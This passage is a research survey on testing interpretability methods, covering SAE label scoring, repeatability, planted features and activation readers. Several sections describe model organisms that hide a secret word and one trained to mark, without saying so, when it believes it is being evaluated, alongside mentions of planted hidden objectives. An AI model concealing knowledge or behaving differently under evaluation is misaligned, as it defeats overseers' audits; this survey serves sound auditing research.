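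Heap and colleagues took models from the open Pythia family, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with three untrained versions. The first was the model before its first training step. The second had every weight replaced with a random number, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. The third kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that first represent each token, and randomised everything else. The team trained SAEs on all of them and had Llama 3.1 70B label and score 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE, mainly by fuzzing.

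They also ran a noise control, which kept the trained weights but gave every token a new random embedding each time it occurred. The model would then receive a different input each time the word "small" appeared, leaving no consistent pattern to label.

On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the untrained versions overlapped with those for the trained model, while the noise control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the trained version scored more clearly above the untrained ones. The noise control shows that the pipeline does not give high scores to everything. It also fits Chen's finding that Llama was not counting marks. If these items contained similar cues and Llama had used them, it should have scored above chance even on features with no pattern.

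The untrained versions probably score well because they still represent the same token in much the same way whenever it occurs, and an SAE can pick this up. One feature from an untrained model was active on the word "papers" and another on "small". Heap and colleagues offer a simple model of how this structure could survive random weights. Suppose that an embedding is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* is a long list, mostly zeros, recording which concepts are present, and *D* packs it into a shorter list. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

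*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The result is a different packing of the same sparse list, so an SAE may still recover the list. Real layers do more than a simple multiplication, and in small experiments random networks also seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

A high score on an untrained subject therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the explainer or the scorer made a mistake. If a feature is active on "papers" and the label mentions the word "papers", the label is correct and its high score is justified. But the score doesn't show that training gave the subject a concept of papers, or that the subject uses the feature for anything. An investigator who wants to know what a subject has learned can conclude very little from a high average score unless an untrained copy scores much lower.

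Averages also hide bad labels. One feature in a partly randomised model activated on the letters "lat" in "latimes", "Dovlatov" and "superlativeness". The explainer labelled it as common nouns, proper nouns and adjectives in various contexts, which would fit almost any text.

To separate simple features from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. If *p*ₜ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token *t*, the spread is the entropy

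*H* = −Σ *p*ₜ log *p*ₜ

A feature active on a single token has an entropy of zero. Entropy tended to be low in the untrained models but rose from layer to layer in the trained ones. High entropy alone is not a sign of abstraction, since the features in the noise control had it too. But some features of the trained Pythia-6.9B had both high entropy and a high score, meaning that they were active on many different tokens and their labels still predicted where they would be active. These features are the best candidates for concepts the subject acquired in training, but they can't be identified from the average score.

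Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores may not show what more SAEs find in trained models, not that they find nothing more. They acknowledge that they studied one family of models with one explainer, and they cite earlier work in which label scores did separate trained single-layer models from random ones. The control also compares populations of features, not individual ones. An untrained model has different features from the trained one, so a particular feature has no untrained version to compare it with.

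### Repeating the pipeline

Even if a label passes these controls with a score of 0.7, the same feature might score differently if someone else ran the pipeline. van der Ben and colleagues tested this on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with up to about 260 features in each experiment. They repeated the procedure with four bodies of text, five random draws of example snippets, two explainers and three rewordings of each label, changing one thing at a time. They also compared three SAE designs. They used the same scorer throughout.

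To measure agreement between repeats, they used the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = σ²(between) / (σ²(between) + σ²(within))

The between-feature variance reflects stable differences in score between features, and the within-feature variance reflects how much one feature's score changes from repeat to repeat. An ICC of 1 means the repeats agree perfectly, and an ICC near 0 means a feature's score on one run does not predict its score on the next. By the usual convention, 0.75 or more is good and less than 0.5 is poor.

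| What changed between repeats | Detection, Pythia | Detection, Apertus | Fuzzing, Pythia | Fuzzing, Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body of text | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Wording of the label | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Detection scores remain consistent when a different explainer writes the label or when the wording changes but the meaning does not. Fuzzing scores do not, which is a serious fault because a label's score should depend on its meaning. Part of this difference may come from the range of the scores, however. Fuzzing scores on Pythia averaged only 0.53 to 0.57, close to chance, and when all features score about the same, even small fluctuations produce a low ICC. The good results for rewording may also be slightly inflated, since the same model wrote the paraphrases and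 scored them.

Neither score is stable when the examples change, and simulation is the less stable of the two, with an ICC of about zero between draws. For one Pythia feature, the explainer wrote almost the same label on all five draws, yet the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The subject model and the SAE were also the same each time, so the snippets used for scoring must have caused the difference. An investigator who saw only the lowest score might have attributed it to a bad label from the explainer or a meaningless feature in the SAE. Comparing the wording of the labels would not have revealed the problem.

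Score changes are harder to interpret when they come from switching to a different text corpus. A feature that responds to programming syntax should score differently on Wikipedia and on computer code, because the feature is specialised. But scores also differed between the Pile and C4, two general collections of mostly web text, where specialisation is a less plausible explanation.

Van der Ben and colleagues then estimated how much each of the five factors contributed to the total variation in scores. SAE design accounted for 0% to 3% in seven of the eight combinations of model and score, and for 15% in the other, detection on Apertus. The text and the draw of examples together accounted for more than half in every case except fuzzing on Apertus, where wording dominated. These shares are approximate. The paper's main text gives 11% where its detailed breakdown gives 15%, and 59% instead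 of 50% for the effect of the draw on Pythia's simulation scores, but the share for SAE design is small in both versions.

SAEs may still differ in quality. The study covered only three designs, and a score that fluctuates this much could easily miss a real difference between them. But if two papers report different average scores for two SAEs, the difference more likely comes from the pipelines than from the SAEs, unless both papers used the same text, sampling and explainer. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with several random draws before comparing SAEs, and treating the results with caution if the ICC is below 0.5. Researchers who pick out individual features should also check that the top-scoring features on different draws overlap at least twice as much as chance would predict.

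All of these repeats except the comparison of designs use the same trained SAE, so they miss variation between training runs. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, retrained SAEs on GPT-2 from different random starting points. They ranked features by how much removing each one worsened the subject's predictions. Of the 50 most important features in one SAE, an average of 47 had no close match in another. The cause was a single direction that dominates GPT-2's activations, which each SAE had divided up differently. Correcting for it made the important features much more reproducible. Without such a correction, a label can be accurate and score consistently, yet describe a feature that exists only because of how one SAE happened to train.

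### Reliable scores and valid scores

Van der Ben and colleagues stress that they measured reliability (whether repeated measurements agree), not validity (whether a score measures what researchers want it to measure). Chen's counting rule ignores the label, so its score on a fixed set of snippets stays the same when the explainer or the wording changes. The score is therefore perfectly reliable by the standard of the last two rows in the table, but it contains no information about the quality of any label. Repeating the pipeline cannot expose a cue present in every repeat, so reliability checks cannot replace shuffled labels and label-free rules.

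Unreliable scores cannot be valid for judging individual features. If a feature scores −0.18 on one draw and 0.73 on the next, neither score is a sound basis for rejecting or trusting its label. Averaging over several draws would help, but finding the cause of a low average still requires a manual audit like the one Kim and colleagues carried out.

Validity also depends on how a researcher intends to use the label. All three scores measure how well a label predicts where a feature is active. OpenAI warned in 2023 that even its high-scoring explanations described only a correlation and could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text. Predicting when a feature is active also doesn't establish what the feature does. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* ran causal tests and found that GPT-4's most confident labels had little or no causal efficacy. Researchers can check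 most directly whether a score reflects a label's accuracy by applying it to features they built themselves, since they already know the right labels.

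## Building subjects whose internals are known

A planted feature is a fact, word, belief or function that researchers put into a subject model, so they know the right explanation in advance and can count the explainer's errors directly. If an explainer finds the planted feature in 8 of 20 subjects that have one, its sensitivity to features of that kind is 40%. If it reports one in 3 of 20 subjects that have none, its specificity is 85%.

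These figures are reliable only if the facts were planted successfully. Suppose researchers fine-tune a subject on documents about an invented person called Thexyx, whose favourite food is a dish called braiseroast. They first need to check, without the explainer, that the subject has learned this. Without this check, they cannot tell whether an explainer that fails to mention braiseroast has made a mistake. As in any test of privileged information, the explainer must not be able to get the answer from the text or from its own memory, so it must not have seen the documents. Finally, the researchers need subjects that never learned about braiseroast, because only these would expose an explainer that always answers "braiseroast".

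### Programs and circuits

The simplest subject with known internals is a computer program. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 2,000 functions. An explainer runs each function on inputs of its choice, then describes what the function does. Some functions do arithmetic or rearrange letters. Others imitate parts of a language model, such as one that scores words by how closely they relate to road transport and one that returns a country's capital unless the country is in Asia.

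Each word function is a language model, Vicuna-13B, instructed to apply a rule, so the researchers had to check that the model followed it. Words that people had associated with a function's concept scored 0.85 on average, and words associated with other concepts scored 0.08.

Schwettmann and colleagues graded each description by giving it to another model with three examples, only one of which came from the function. An accurate description should lead the model to the right example, and guessing succeeds a third of the time. GPT-4's descriptions of the letter functions scored 0.82, but GPT-4 wrote code that exactly reproduced the same functions only 23% of the time, so the test is lenient towards vague descriptions. Llama-2's descriptions scored 0.33, which is chance. Llama-2 often made up a function's output without running the function.

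The best explainer failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Because the researchers knew the right answers, they could see why some descriptions failed. On functions that respond to a concept, GPT-4 scored 0.56 when it chose its own test words and 0.89 when it started from a list of ten, two of which were related to the concept. When it chose its own words, it tended to begin with everyday ones such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that responds to arachnids. It was poor at finding the right evidence, though it could usually name the concept once it had that evidence.

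An explainer sees only the inputs and outputs of these functions, so they do not test whether it can interpret a network's internals. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) makes the internals known too, using a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. One program computes, at each position in a string, the share of characters so far that are "x". For "xacx", the outputs are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Each activation in the compiled model has 14 numbers. Twelve encode the input, one indicates whether the current character is "x", and one holds the running share. One layer computes the "x" indicator, and a later layer averages it over the positions so far. Because the compiler set the roles of these two numbers, an explanation that gives either one a different role is wrong.

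Unlike trained models, compiled models have mostly zero weights and give each variable its own place in the activation, so an explainer never has to deal with superposition. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (*InterpBench*, 2024) instead trained 86 small transformers to carry out known algorithms, most of them taken from compiled programs.

A network trained only to give the right outputs may compute them in the wrong place. If the algorithm is 3*x* + 2, the component that should do the whole calculation might do only part of it, while a component that should be idle does the rest. Gupta and colleagues prevented this by swapping activations between inputs during training. Swapping the activation of a component that belonged to the algorithm had to change the output exactly as the algorithm's output would change, and swapping the activation of any other component had to leave the output the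 same. They trained the networks until they met both conditions on all of the validation data.

Gupta and colleagues then checked the networks with interventions not used in training. When they replaced each component's activation with its average, only the planted components affected the output. When they used zeros instead, other components mattered too. They acknowledge that the planted circuits may therefore not fully describe how the networks work, although many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test. Even when researchers train a network to use a particular mechanism, they may not know everything about how it works.

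### Facts about invented people

Researchers can plant facts in a language model by fine-tuning it. Li and colleagues did this to test whether an activation reader reports the subject model's knowledge or its own. Their dataset, PersonaQA, describes 72 fictional people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. Other models wrote 250 biographies and 250 interviews for each person, and the researchers fine-tuned subject models on these texts.

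The dataset has three versions. In the original, the facts fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled version, he comes from France and likes skiing. The fantasy version contains only invented names and answers, such as Gravos Brixuna of Veloria, who plays zephyrball. In each test, the subject processed only a sentence such as "My name is Mohammad Aziz", and the reader answered questions from the subject's activations.

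The table shows the share of questions that a reader trained on the LatentQA data answered correctly. Llama 3.1 8B was both the subject and the reader. The last two rows come from a larger fantasy dataset.

| What the subject learned | Did the reader learn such facts? | Country | Food | Drink | Music | Sport | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible facts | No | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
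| Shuffled facts | No | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Shuffled facts, but answers marked against the plausible ones | No | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Fantasy facts | No | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fantasy facts, larger dataset | Yes | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Nothing | Yes | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

When the subject had been taught plausible facts, the reader named the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for an ordinary model that had only the text. When the facts were shuffled, the reader's score fell to 3%. Li and colleagues also marked its answers for the shuffled subject against the plausible facts, which that subject had never been taught, and 94% of the countries were correct. The reader had evidently recovered the name from the activations and guessed the country from the name, so its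 higher score on the plausible facts does not show that it had privileged information.

Patchscopes seemed to do better on the shuffled facts, scoring 24% for sports and 27% for board games, but it again had several attempts at each question, one for each of the explainer's 32 layers. An ordinary model with 32 attempts and no activations scored 19% on both.

The zeros for the fantasy facts are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues had confirmed that the subject had learned many of these facts. Given the start of a sentence about a person, it supplied the right country 86% of the time and the right board game 50%. But to answer correctly, the reader would have had to produce words it had never seen, such as "zephyrball". Also, when the subject has processed only a person's name, its activations may not contain that person's favourite drink.

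The larger dataset addresses both problems. It has 200 invented people but at most ten possible answers to each question, which left enough examples per answer to train probes. The probes scored between 0.18 and 0.38 on people they weren't trained on, so the activations probably contained some of the information. Li and colleagues also trained the reader on the facts about some of the people, which gave it the vocabulary, and tested it on the others. Its average score rose from zero to 0.24.

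Li and colleagues then reversed the arrangement, so that the reader had learned about the invented people but the subject, an ordinary copy of Llama, had not. A faithful reader should have reported nothing, but this one averaged 0.27. They conclude that it was reporting its own knowledge.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks when the scores are compared with zero, because a reader can score about 0.10 by learning the ten possible answers and picking one at random. The 0.12 for countries is little better than that. The other scores, from 0.23 to 0.45, are well above 0.10, but if some answers are more common than others, a reader could also beat 0.10 by always giving the most common one. The Patchscopes scores, from 0.24 to 0.50, are even less informative, since 32 independent random picks from ten answers would include the right one 97% of the time.

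More revealingly, the reader's average did not fall when the subject lost its knowledge. This comparison is also flawed, because the reader had knowledge of the people in the reversed test but not of those in the earlier one, and that knowledge may have made up for the missing information. Still, these two rows give no evidence that the subject's knowledge helped the reader.

Accuracy is also the wrong measure for the reversed test. The subject has no information about these people, so any answer the reader attributes to it is a false report, even if the answer matches the invented biography. Measuring specificity would require counting how often the reader gave any answer at all.

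Later readers have done somewhat better. Karvonen and colleagues rebuilt the shuffled version with 100 people, and their readers for open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with 5% for untrained models. A reader for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The planted facts were brittle, though. The subjects answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the people correctly but were close to chance on yes/no questions about the same facts. Checking only with open-ended questions would have given too much confidence that the facts were there for a reader to find.

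### Secret words

A secret word is easier to grade than a biography, because there is one short answer and no stereotype to guess it from. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) created the subjects for the game Taboo that many later studies of readers have used. They fine-tuned 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, each on conversations about a different common noun, in which the assistant gives hints and the user either guesses wrongly or asks for another. The word never appears, so the subject has to work out what the hints have in common.

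Cywiński and colleagues verified that the subjects had learned their words and did not reveal them. Asking directly never produced the word, and more elaborate prompts did so about 2% of the time. But another model, Gemma 3 12B, guessed the word from the hints in a single response 55% of the time, and within ten responses for 95% of the subjects. The hints could hardly have been that good if the subjects had not learned the words. The researchers also examined the subjects with the logit lens, which converts an activation from a middle layer into probabilities for the next token. In one subject, the word "smile" became highly probable in the later layers although the subject never wrote it.

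Good hints make the planting easy to verify, but a reader could cheat by recovering the hints through text inversion and solving the riddle, as Gemma 3 did. This may partly explain why Bersia and Gaintseva's reader did so well on subjects that were giving hints. It is safer to take the activations before the subject has written anything.

In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) used activations from the end of the user's message (for example, "Hint me"), which was the same for all 20 subjects. A reader without the activations could therefore be right at most one time in twenty, and every reader they tested did better.

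### Using secret words to calibrate a reader's confidence

Activation readers answer just as fluently whether or not they have found anything. Investigators want a confidence score that shows which answers to trust, and planted secrets let them test one. Torrielli and colleagues compared five kinds of score on four readers, built on Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. They used every combination of 20 words, 100 messages and 3 questions, which gave 6,000 test items.

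A score is well calibrated if answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. To measure this, researchers sort the answers into ten bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) · |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

where *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in bin *b*, *N* is the total number, and the accuracy and confidence are averages within the bin. For example, the reader for Gemma-2-9B stated 100% confidence in practically every answer and was right 21.7% of the time, so its calibration error was 0.783.

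A reader could achieve a low error by always giving its average accuracy as the score, which would not help anyone decide which answers to trust. Torrielli and colleagues therefore also measured how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones, using the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance. The table gives the range across the four readers.

| Source of the confidence score | Accuracy of the answers | Calibration error | Separation of right from wrong |
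|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each of the 20 candidate words | 0.53–0.65 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.22–0.43 | 0.06–0.18 | 0.72–0.89 |
| Probability of the word in the reader's answer | 0.22–0.43 | 0.04–0.26 | 0.67–0.91 |
| Probability of the label "very high" for its confidence | 0.22–0.43 | 0.07–0.43 | 0.64–0.81 |
| A number from 0 to 100 that the reader writes | 0.22–0.43 | 0.56–0.78 | 0.40–0.53 |

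Scoring the 20 candidate words worked best. The researchers computed the probability that the reader would answer with each word, chose the most probable one, and measured confidence by dividing its probability by the total for all 20. For every reader, at least 90% of the answers in the more confident half were correct.

Scoring the 20 candidate words also raised accuracy, which shows that many of the earlier misses were not caused by a lack of information. Almost all wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words and were either generic, such as "secret" or "password", or blank. On those items, scoring the candidates still found the right word between a third and half of the time. The reader had information about the secret word but gave too much probability to generic words when answering freely.

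Without a list of candidates, the investigator can ask the question 20 times, as Bauer and colleagues did, and use the share of the most common answer as the confidence. When a subject was hiding the word "blue", for instance, this method gave 75% confidence to a correct answer and 10% to an incorrect one. How closely agreement matches accuracy depends on the randomness of the sampling, and five planted words were enough to set that randomness well.

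The reader's stated confidence is not a reliable guide to whether its answer is correct. The reader gave 100% for both answers in the "blue" example, and one of the four readers stated higher confidence, on average, when it was wrong. The reader does have some information about its own reliability, because the probabilities it assigns to a fixed set of labels, from "very low" to "very high", are more informative than the number it writes. Torrielli and colleagues suggest that the written number reflects a general tendency of chat models to express high confidence whatever the circumstances.

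All the subjects had a secret, and scoring the candidates always returns one of the 20 words, so the experiment doesn't show how confident the reader would be about a subject without a secret. One could test this by running the same procedure on the original models, then set the threshold high enough to reject most of those answers. In an audit, an investigator looking for an unknown objective also has no list of candidates, so the free-text results are more relevant there.

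### Injected concepts and planted beliefs

Fine-tuning can change a subject in ways that researchers did not intend. They can instead plant a concept temporarily by adding a vector that represents it to the subject's activations. They then know which concept they added, at which layer and how strongly, and they can remove it for a control run. Karvonen and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Lindsey in which language models could sometimes notice such an injection and describe the concept. However, an injected vector may push the activations into a state that the subject would never reach by itself.

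Secret words and injected concepts are arbitrary additions to the subject. Safety researchers are often more interested in beliefs that the subject forms in response to its situation, such as the belief that it is being tested. This belief may change from one prompt to the next, so each prompt needs its own label. To get these labels, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* trains Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it believes it is being evaluated, without mentioning this belief in its reasoning.

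The researchers first trained the subject on about 164,000 synthetic documents (some 90 million tokens) about a fictional company whose "X100" models use the symbol in this way. The subject then used the symbol, but it also reasoned at length about whether it was being tested. The researchers suppressed that reasoning in a second stage of training, in which they removed it from transcripts and trained the subject to prefer the edited versions. Other researchers have used synthetic documents to plant hidden objectives.

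To check that the symbol reflected a belief about evaluation, the researchers used the system prompt to tell the subject whether it was being evaluated. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the symbol appeared in 5% of answers when the prompt didn't mention evaluation, 94% when it said the subject was being evaluated, and none when it said the subject was not. Adding an "evaluation" vector to the activations raised the rate to 41%. The original model almost never used the symbol.

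The symbol does not capture every kind of recognition. It appeared in nearly all answers to multiple-choice exam questions. On individual prompts, it tended to appear where the original model had remarked that the question looked like a test, but not where that model had remarked on the intention behind a request, which happened mostly on safety benchmarks. If a reader reported evaluation awareness on a HarmBench prompt and the symbol was absent, the report would count as false, even though the subject might have recognised the test from the intention behind the request.

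With these labels, the researchers tested three ways of reading the belief from activations before the symbol appeared. They scored each method by its median area under the ROC curve across four benchmarks. The best of ten probes reached 0.66. The best version of the Jacobian Lens, which translates activations into scores for words, reached 0.72, and an activation reader reached 0.63. These figures are somewhat inflated because each is the best of many variants tried. On one benchmark, all three methods were close to chance.

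Even the higher scores may not reflect the belief. On BBH, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles, the prompts began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the symbol with a score of 0.97. A method could do well there by detecting the word, so planted labels still need a text-only baseline.

### Whether planted features resemble natural ones

A reader's sensitivity to planted features is useful only if it is evidence of how well the reader detects features that nobody planted. Planted features might be easier to detect. Karvonen and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning on a narrow topic leaves easily readable traces in the activations. This objection applies to the original Taboo subjects, because Cywiński and colleagues trained them only on the game. A reader could succeed on such a subject because the secret word is unusually prominent,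 but miss a secret that the subject learned in ordinary training.

The usual remedy is to dilute the training data with ordinary conversations. These made up 90% of the data for the version of the Taboo subjects that Karvonen and colleagues used, and their reader still found some of the secret words. Dilution makes the subject more realistic, but it can weaken what the researchers wanted to plant.

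Karvonen and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained six subjects to give bad advice about finance, extreme sports or medicine. Such training sometimes makes a model misbehave on unrelated topics too. After the researchers made half of the training data ordinary chat, only one of the six subjects still misbehaved in this broader way. An investigating model that used the reader's answers averaged about 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the kind of bad advice. A higher score required noticing a more general problem with the subject, which most of these subjects may not have had.

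Planted features can also differ from natural ones in ways that favour one method over another. When Gupta and colleagues used their transformers to compare methods of finding circuits, a method that intervenes on a network's connections clearly beat one that relies on gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes. An earlier comparison had found little difference between the two. The planted networks had unusually small gradients, possibly because the researchers had trained them until they made no errors, and this may have put the gradient method at a disadvantage. However, a different gradient method did about as well as the intervention method.

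Gupta and colleagues argue that a method which fails on such small, simple networks will not give faithful results on large ones. This is reasonable if planted features are always easier to find, but the small gradients suggest that some are harder. The facts in PersonaQA may be harder too, since the subjects could recall them only when asked in certain ways. Neither failure nor success on a planted feature therefore shows conclusively whether a reader works.

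The study of evaluation awareness answers the objection better. Qwen3.5-27B could already recognise tests, and the researchers planted a signal that reveals when the subject is using that ability. The feature that a reader has to find is therefore closer to a natural one. The subject's training may still have altered how it recognises tests, and the researchers consider the subject an easy case because it relies on conspicuous cues. They have also built only one such subject.

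For most other features, investigators have to rely on imperfect plants, and results vary widely even among similar ones. In experiments by Torrielli and colleagues, accuracy varied about tenfold between secret words. The best layer to read also differed between models. On Qwen3.6-27B, the reader's accuracy was 6% with activations from halfway through the network and 41% with those from three-quarters through. The researchers could choose the better layer because they knew the words. Someone investigating a natural secret would have to assume that it is readable at the same depth, and would do better to use a range of plausible sensitivities than the average from one set of plants.

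## Finding which stage produced a wrong explanation

A planted feature can show that an explanation is wrong without showing why. Suppose a subject model is hiding the word "leaf" and an activation reader answers "flag". For the reader to get credit for "leaf", the subject's activations have to contain information about the word, that information has to reach the reader's layers, the reader has to put it into words, and the scorer has to accept the answer. An investigator can check these steps in sequence until one fails.

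| Step | How to check it | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Present in the subject's activations | Train a probe on them, or try another reader | The subject lacks the information, or the investigator chose the wrong layer or tokens |
| Received by the explainer | Train a probe on the explainer's own activations | The information got lost on the way in |
| Reported by the explainer | Read the answer and look up the probability of the right one | The explainer has the information but does not express it |
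| Recognised by the scorer | Read the answers by hand, or use another scorer | The explanation was right and the score is wrong |

The order of the checks matters because a later one means little if an earlier one has failed. For example, a reader can't report a word that was never in the activations.

### A reader that stopped naming one word

The most complete example of this sequence is Bersia and Gaintseva's study of readers that became worse at reading their own subjects. The subjects were copies of Qwen3-8B, each hiding one of the words "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book". The readers all learned from the same questions and answers and differed only in whether their training activations came from the original model, a subject with a different secret word, or a subject with the same secret word as the one under test.

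The table shows how often each kind of reader named the exact word, averaged over the five words. The subjects had trained only on conversations in which they gave clues.

| What the subject was doing | Reader trained on the original model | Reader trained on a different word | Reader trained on the same word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a clue | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Responding to demands for the word | 74% | 50% | 18% |
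| Thinking about the word without revealing it | 82% | 51% | 18% |
| Giving a fixed reply such as "I understand." | 68% | 4% | Below 1% |
| Answering an unrelated question | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Training on any subject with a secret made a reader worse in general, and training on a subject with the same word made it worse still. Bersia and Gaintseva emphasise the second effect, which they call a concept-specific blind spot. This effect is clear when the subject gives clues. With the fixed replies, readers trained on a different word fail too, so almost all of the damage is general.

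The blind spot was also much smaller for less extreme subjects. When half of a subject's training data was ordinary conversation, the three figures for clues were about 78%, 73% and 66%. For subjects trained to refuse requests for the word, they were about 44%, 39% and 37%.

### Tracing the missing word

To check that the word was present, Bersia and Gaintseva averaged each subject's activations over its reply and trained probes to tell which of the five words the subject was hiding, or whether it was the original model. The probes were right more than 98% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing, even when the subject was working out 15 times 27.

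The researchers warn that the probes may have detected something other than the word. Each word had only four subjects, and replies from the same subjects appeared in both the training and test data. Fine-tuning changes a model in many ways, so a probe could have learned to identify each of the 20 checkpoints (saved versions of the model) and match it to its word. This is a serious possibility because, on the unrelated questions, the probes succeeded while the best reader never named the word. A stricter test would train the probe on some subjects and test it only on others.

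A further experiment comes close to that test. Probes trained on one type of subject, such as those that give clues, often worked on another type, such as those that refuse, when both had the same secret word. Because these were different checkpoints, the result counts against the simplest version of the objection. But the subjects that refuse had also been trained on the clue conversations, so the probes may still have picked up traces of the shared data.

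The logit lens provides better evidence than a probe. Bersia and Gaintseva subtracted the original model's average activation from the subject's and converted the difference into token scores. For subjects giving clues, "wave", "leaf" and "moon" were among the top ten of about 152,000 tokens, "flag" was in the top 50 and "book" was in the top 1,000. With the labels shuffled, the typical rank was about 78,000. A probe could recognise a checkpoint from an arbitrary mark left by fine-tuning, but such a mark would be unlikely to give the right word a high score.

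The reader trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time from the same activations, which is the strongest evidence that the word was present. This reader named none of the five words when the subject model was answering unrelated questions, so it was not just guessing them.

The next step is to check whether the word reached the readers that failed to name it. Probes trained on a late layer of these readers identified the subject's word 93% of the time when the subject was giving clues, compared with 94% for the reader trained on the original model and 20% for guessing. The checkpoint problem probably applies here too, because the data came from only ten subjects. The activations also came from the tokens of the reader's own answer. If a reader always answered "tree" for the same subject, a probe could identify that subject from the wrong answer.

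At the same late layer, the logit lens shows how close the readers came to naming the hidden word. For the subject hiding "leaf", that word had a median rank of 3 in the reader trained on the original model, 15 to 367 in the readers trained on other words, and 8,788 in the reader trained on "leaf". All of these readers received activations from the same subject, so the differences must come from the readers, regardless of what the probes detected.

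The failing readers were often just as confident. In a representative set of answers about "leaf", the reader trained on that word gave its top answer a probability of 0.86, versus 0.80 for the reader trained on the original model. On average, readers trained on the same word spread their probability over more alternatives than the original-model reader when the subject gave clues, but over fewer when the subject had been trained to refuse. Readers trained on other words showed similar shifts, so uncertainty would not have reliably revealed the blind spot.

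Each reader is an ordinary copy of Qwen3-8B with a trained update added to every layer. To find where in the reader the problem arose, the researchers removed the update from six layers at a time and measured the probability of the right word on 20 replies per subject. Removing it from layers 18 to 23 raised the probability by a factor of 1.5 to 3, and removing it from layers 12 to 17 helped almost as much. Removing it from the first six layers reduced the probability almost to zero, presumably because the reader needs those updates to read activations at all.

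This is causal evidence that training changed the middle layers in a way that keeps the word out of the answer. It does not show that the blind spot for that particular word is in those layers, because Bersia and Gaintseva tested each reader only on its own word, and the removal may also have undone some of the general damage. Testing whether the same removal helps equally with other words would settle this.

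A subject trained to hide both "leaf" and "moon" tests more cleanly whether the blind spot is specific to one word. The reader trained on the original model gave "leaf" an average probability of 0.060 and "moon" 0.320. The reader trained on "leaf" gave them 0.011 and 0.239, a drop of most of the probability for "leaf" but only a quarter for "moon". The reader trained on "moon" gave them 0.069 and 0.143, a drop of more than half for "moon" and none for "leaf". Each reader received both words in the same activations, so neither the subject nor a general loss of ability can explain this pattern.

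The last step is to check the scorer. Exact matching counts "foliage" as a failure, although that answer shows the reader found something. Bersia and Gaintseva had Claude Sonnet grade the answers and also accept close associates of the word. This raised the three scores for clues from 94%, 71% and 35% to 99%, 86% and 51%. Strict scoring had accounted for about a quarter of the failing readers' misses, but the order of the readers stayed the same, so the main fault is in the reporting step.

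The reader may have learned to ignore the secret word's trace because it was present in the activations throughout training, while the correct answers never mentioned the word. The researchers have not identified the exact mechanism, and they studied only one base model and five words. But the result counts against auditing a suspect model with a reader trained on that same model. If the model has a hidden goal that affects all of its activations, the training could teach the reader to ignore that goal. Comparing the reader with one trained on an earlier version of the model would help reveal this.

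### Auditing apparent failures by hand

Scoring was easy here because the researchers had planted the word. For most SAE features, the only available answer is a label that another model wrote, and that label may be wrong. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, measured how much this matters.

Researchers trained explainers to label a feature of Llama-3.1-8B from its direction, the list of numbers that defines it, without text snippets. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each label with the one on Neuronpedia. The researchers then took 100 labels to which the judge had given the lowest possible score and looked for the cause of each apparent failure.

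| Cause of the low score | Share |
|---|---|
| The reference label was wrong, vague or incomplete | 43.5% |
| The explainer made an error | 27% |
| The feature was too rarely active to describe well | 18% |
| The judge rejected a label that matched | 11% |

In one case, the feature was active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". The explainer correctly described them as phrases that express a contrast, while Neuronpedia's label described technical terms related to computation. The judge correctly found that the two labels had nothing in common, and the evaluation counted this as a failure of the explainer even though Neuronpedia's label was the wrong one.

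The 27% excludes rare features, those active less than 0.001% of the time, which Li, Guo and colleagues also classify as explainer errors, though understandable ones. Including them, the explainer was at fault in 45% of the cases by their definition. The choice of evidence could also be to blame for the rare-feature errors, since any explainer would find it hard to learn a feature from few examples. With 100 cases, sampling error alone puts the 27% anywhere from about 18% to 36%.

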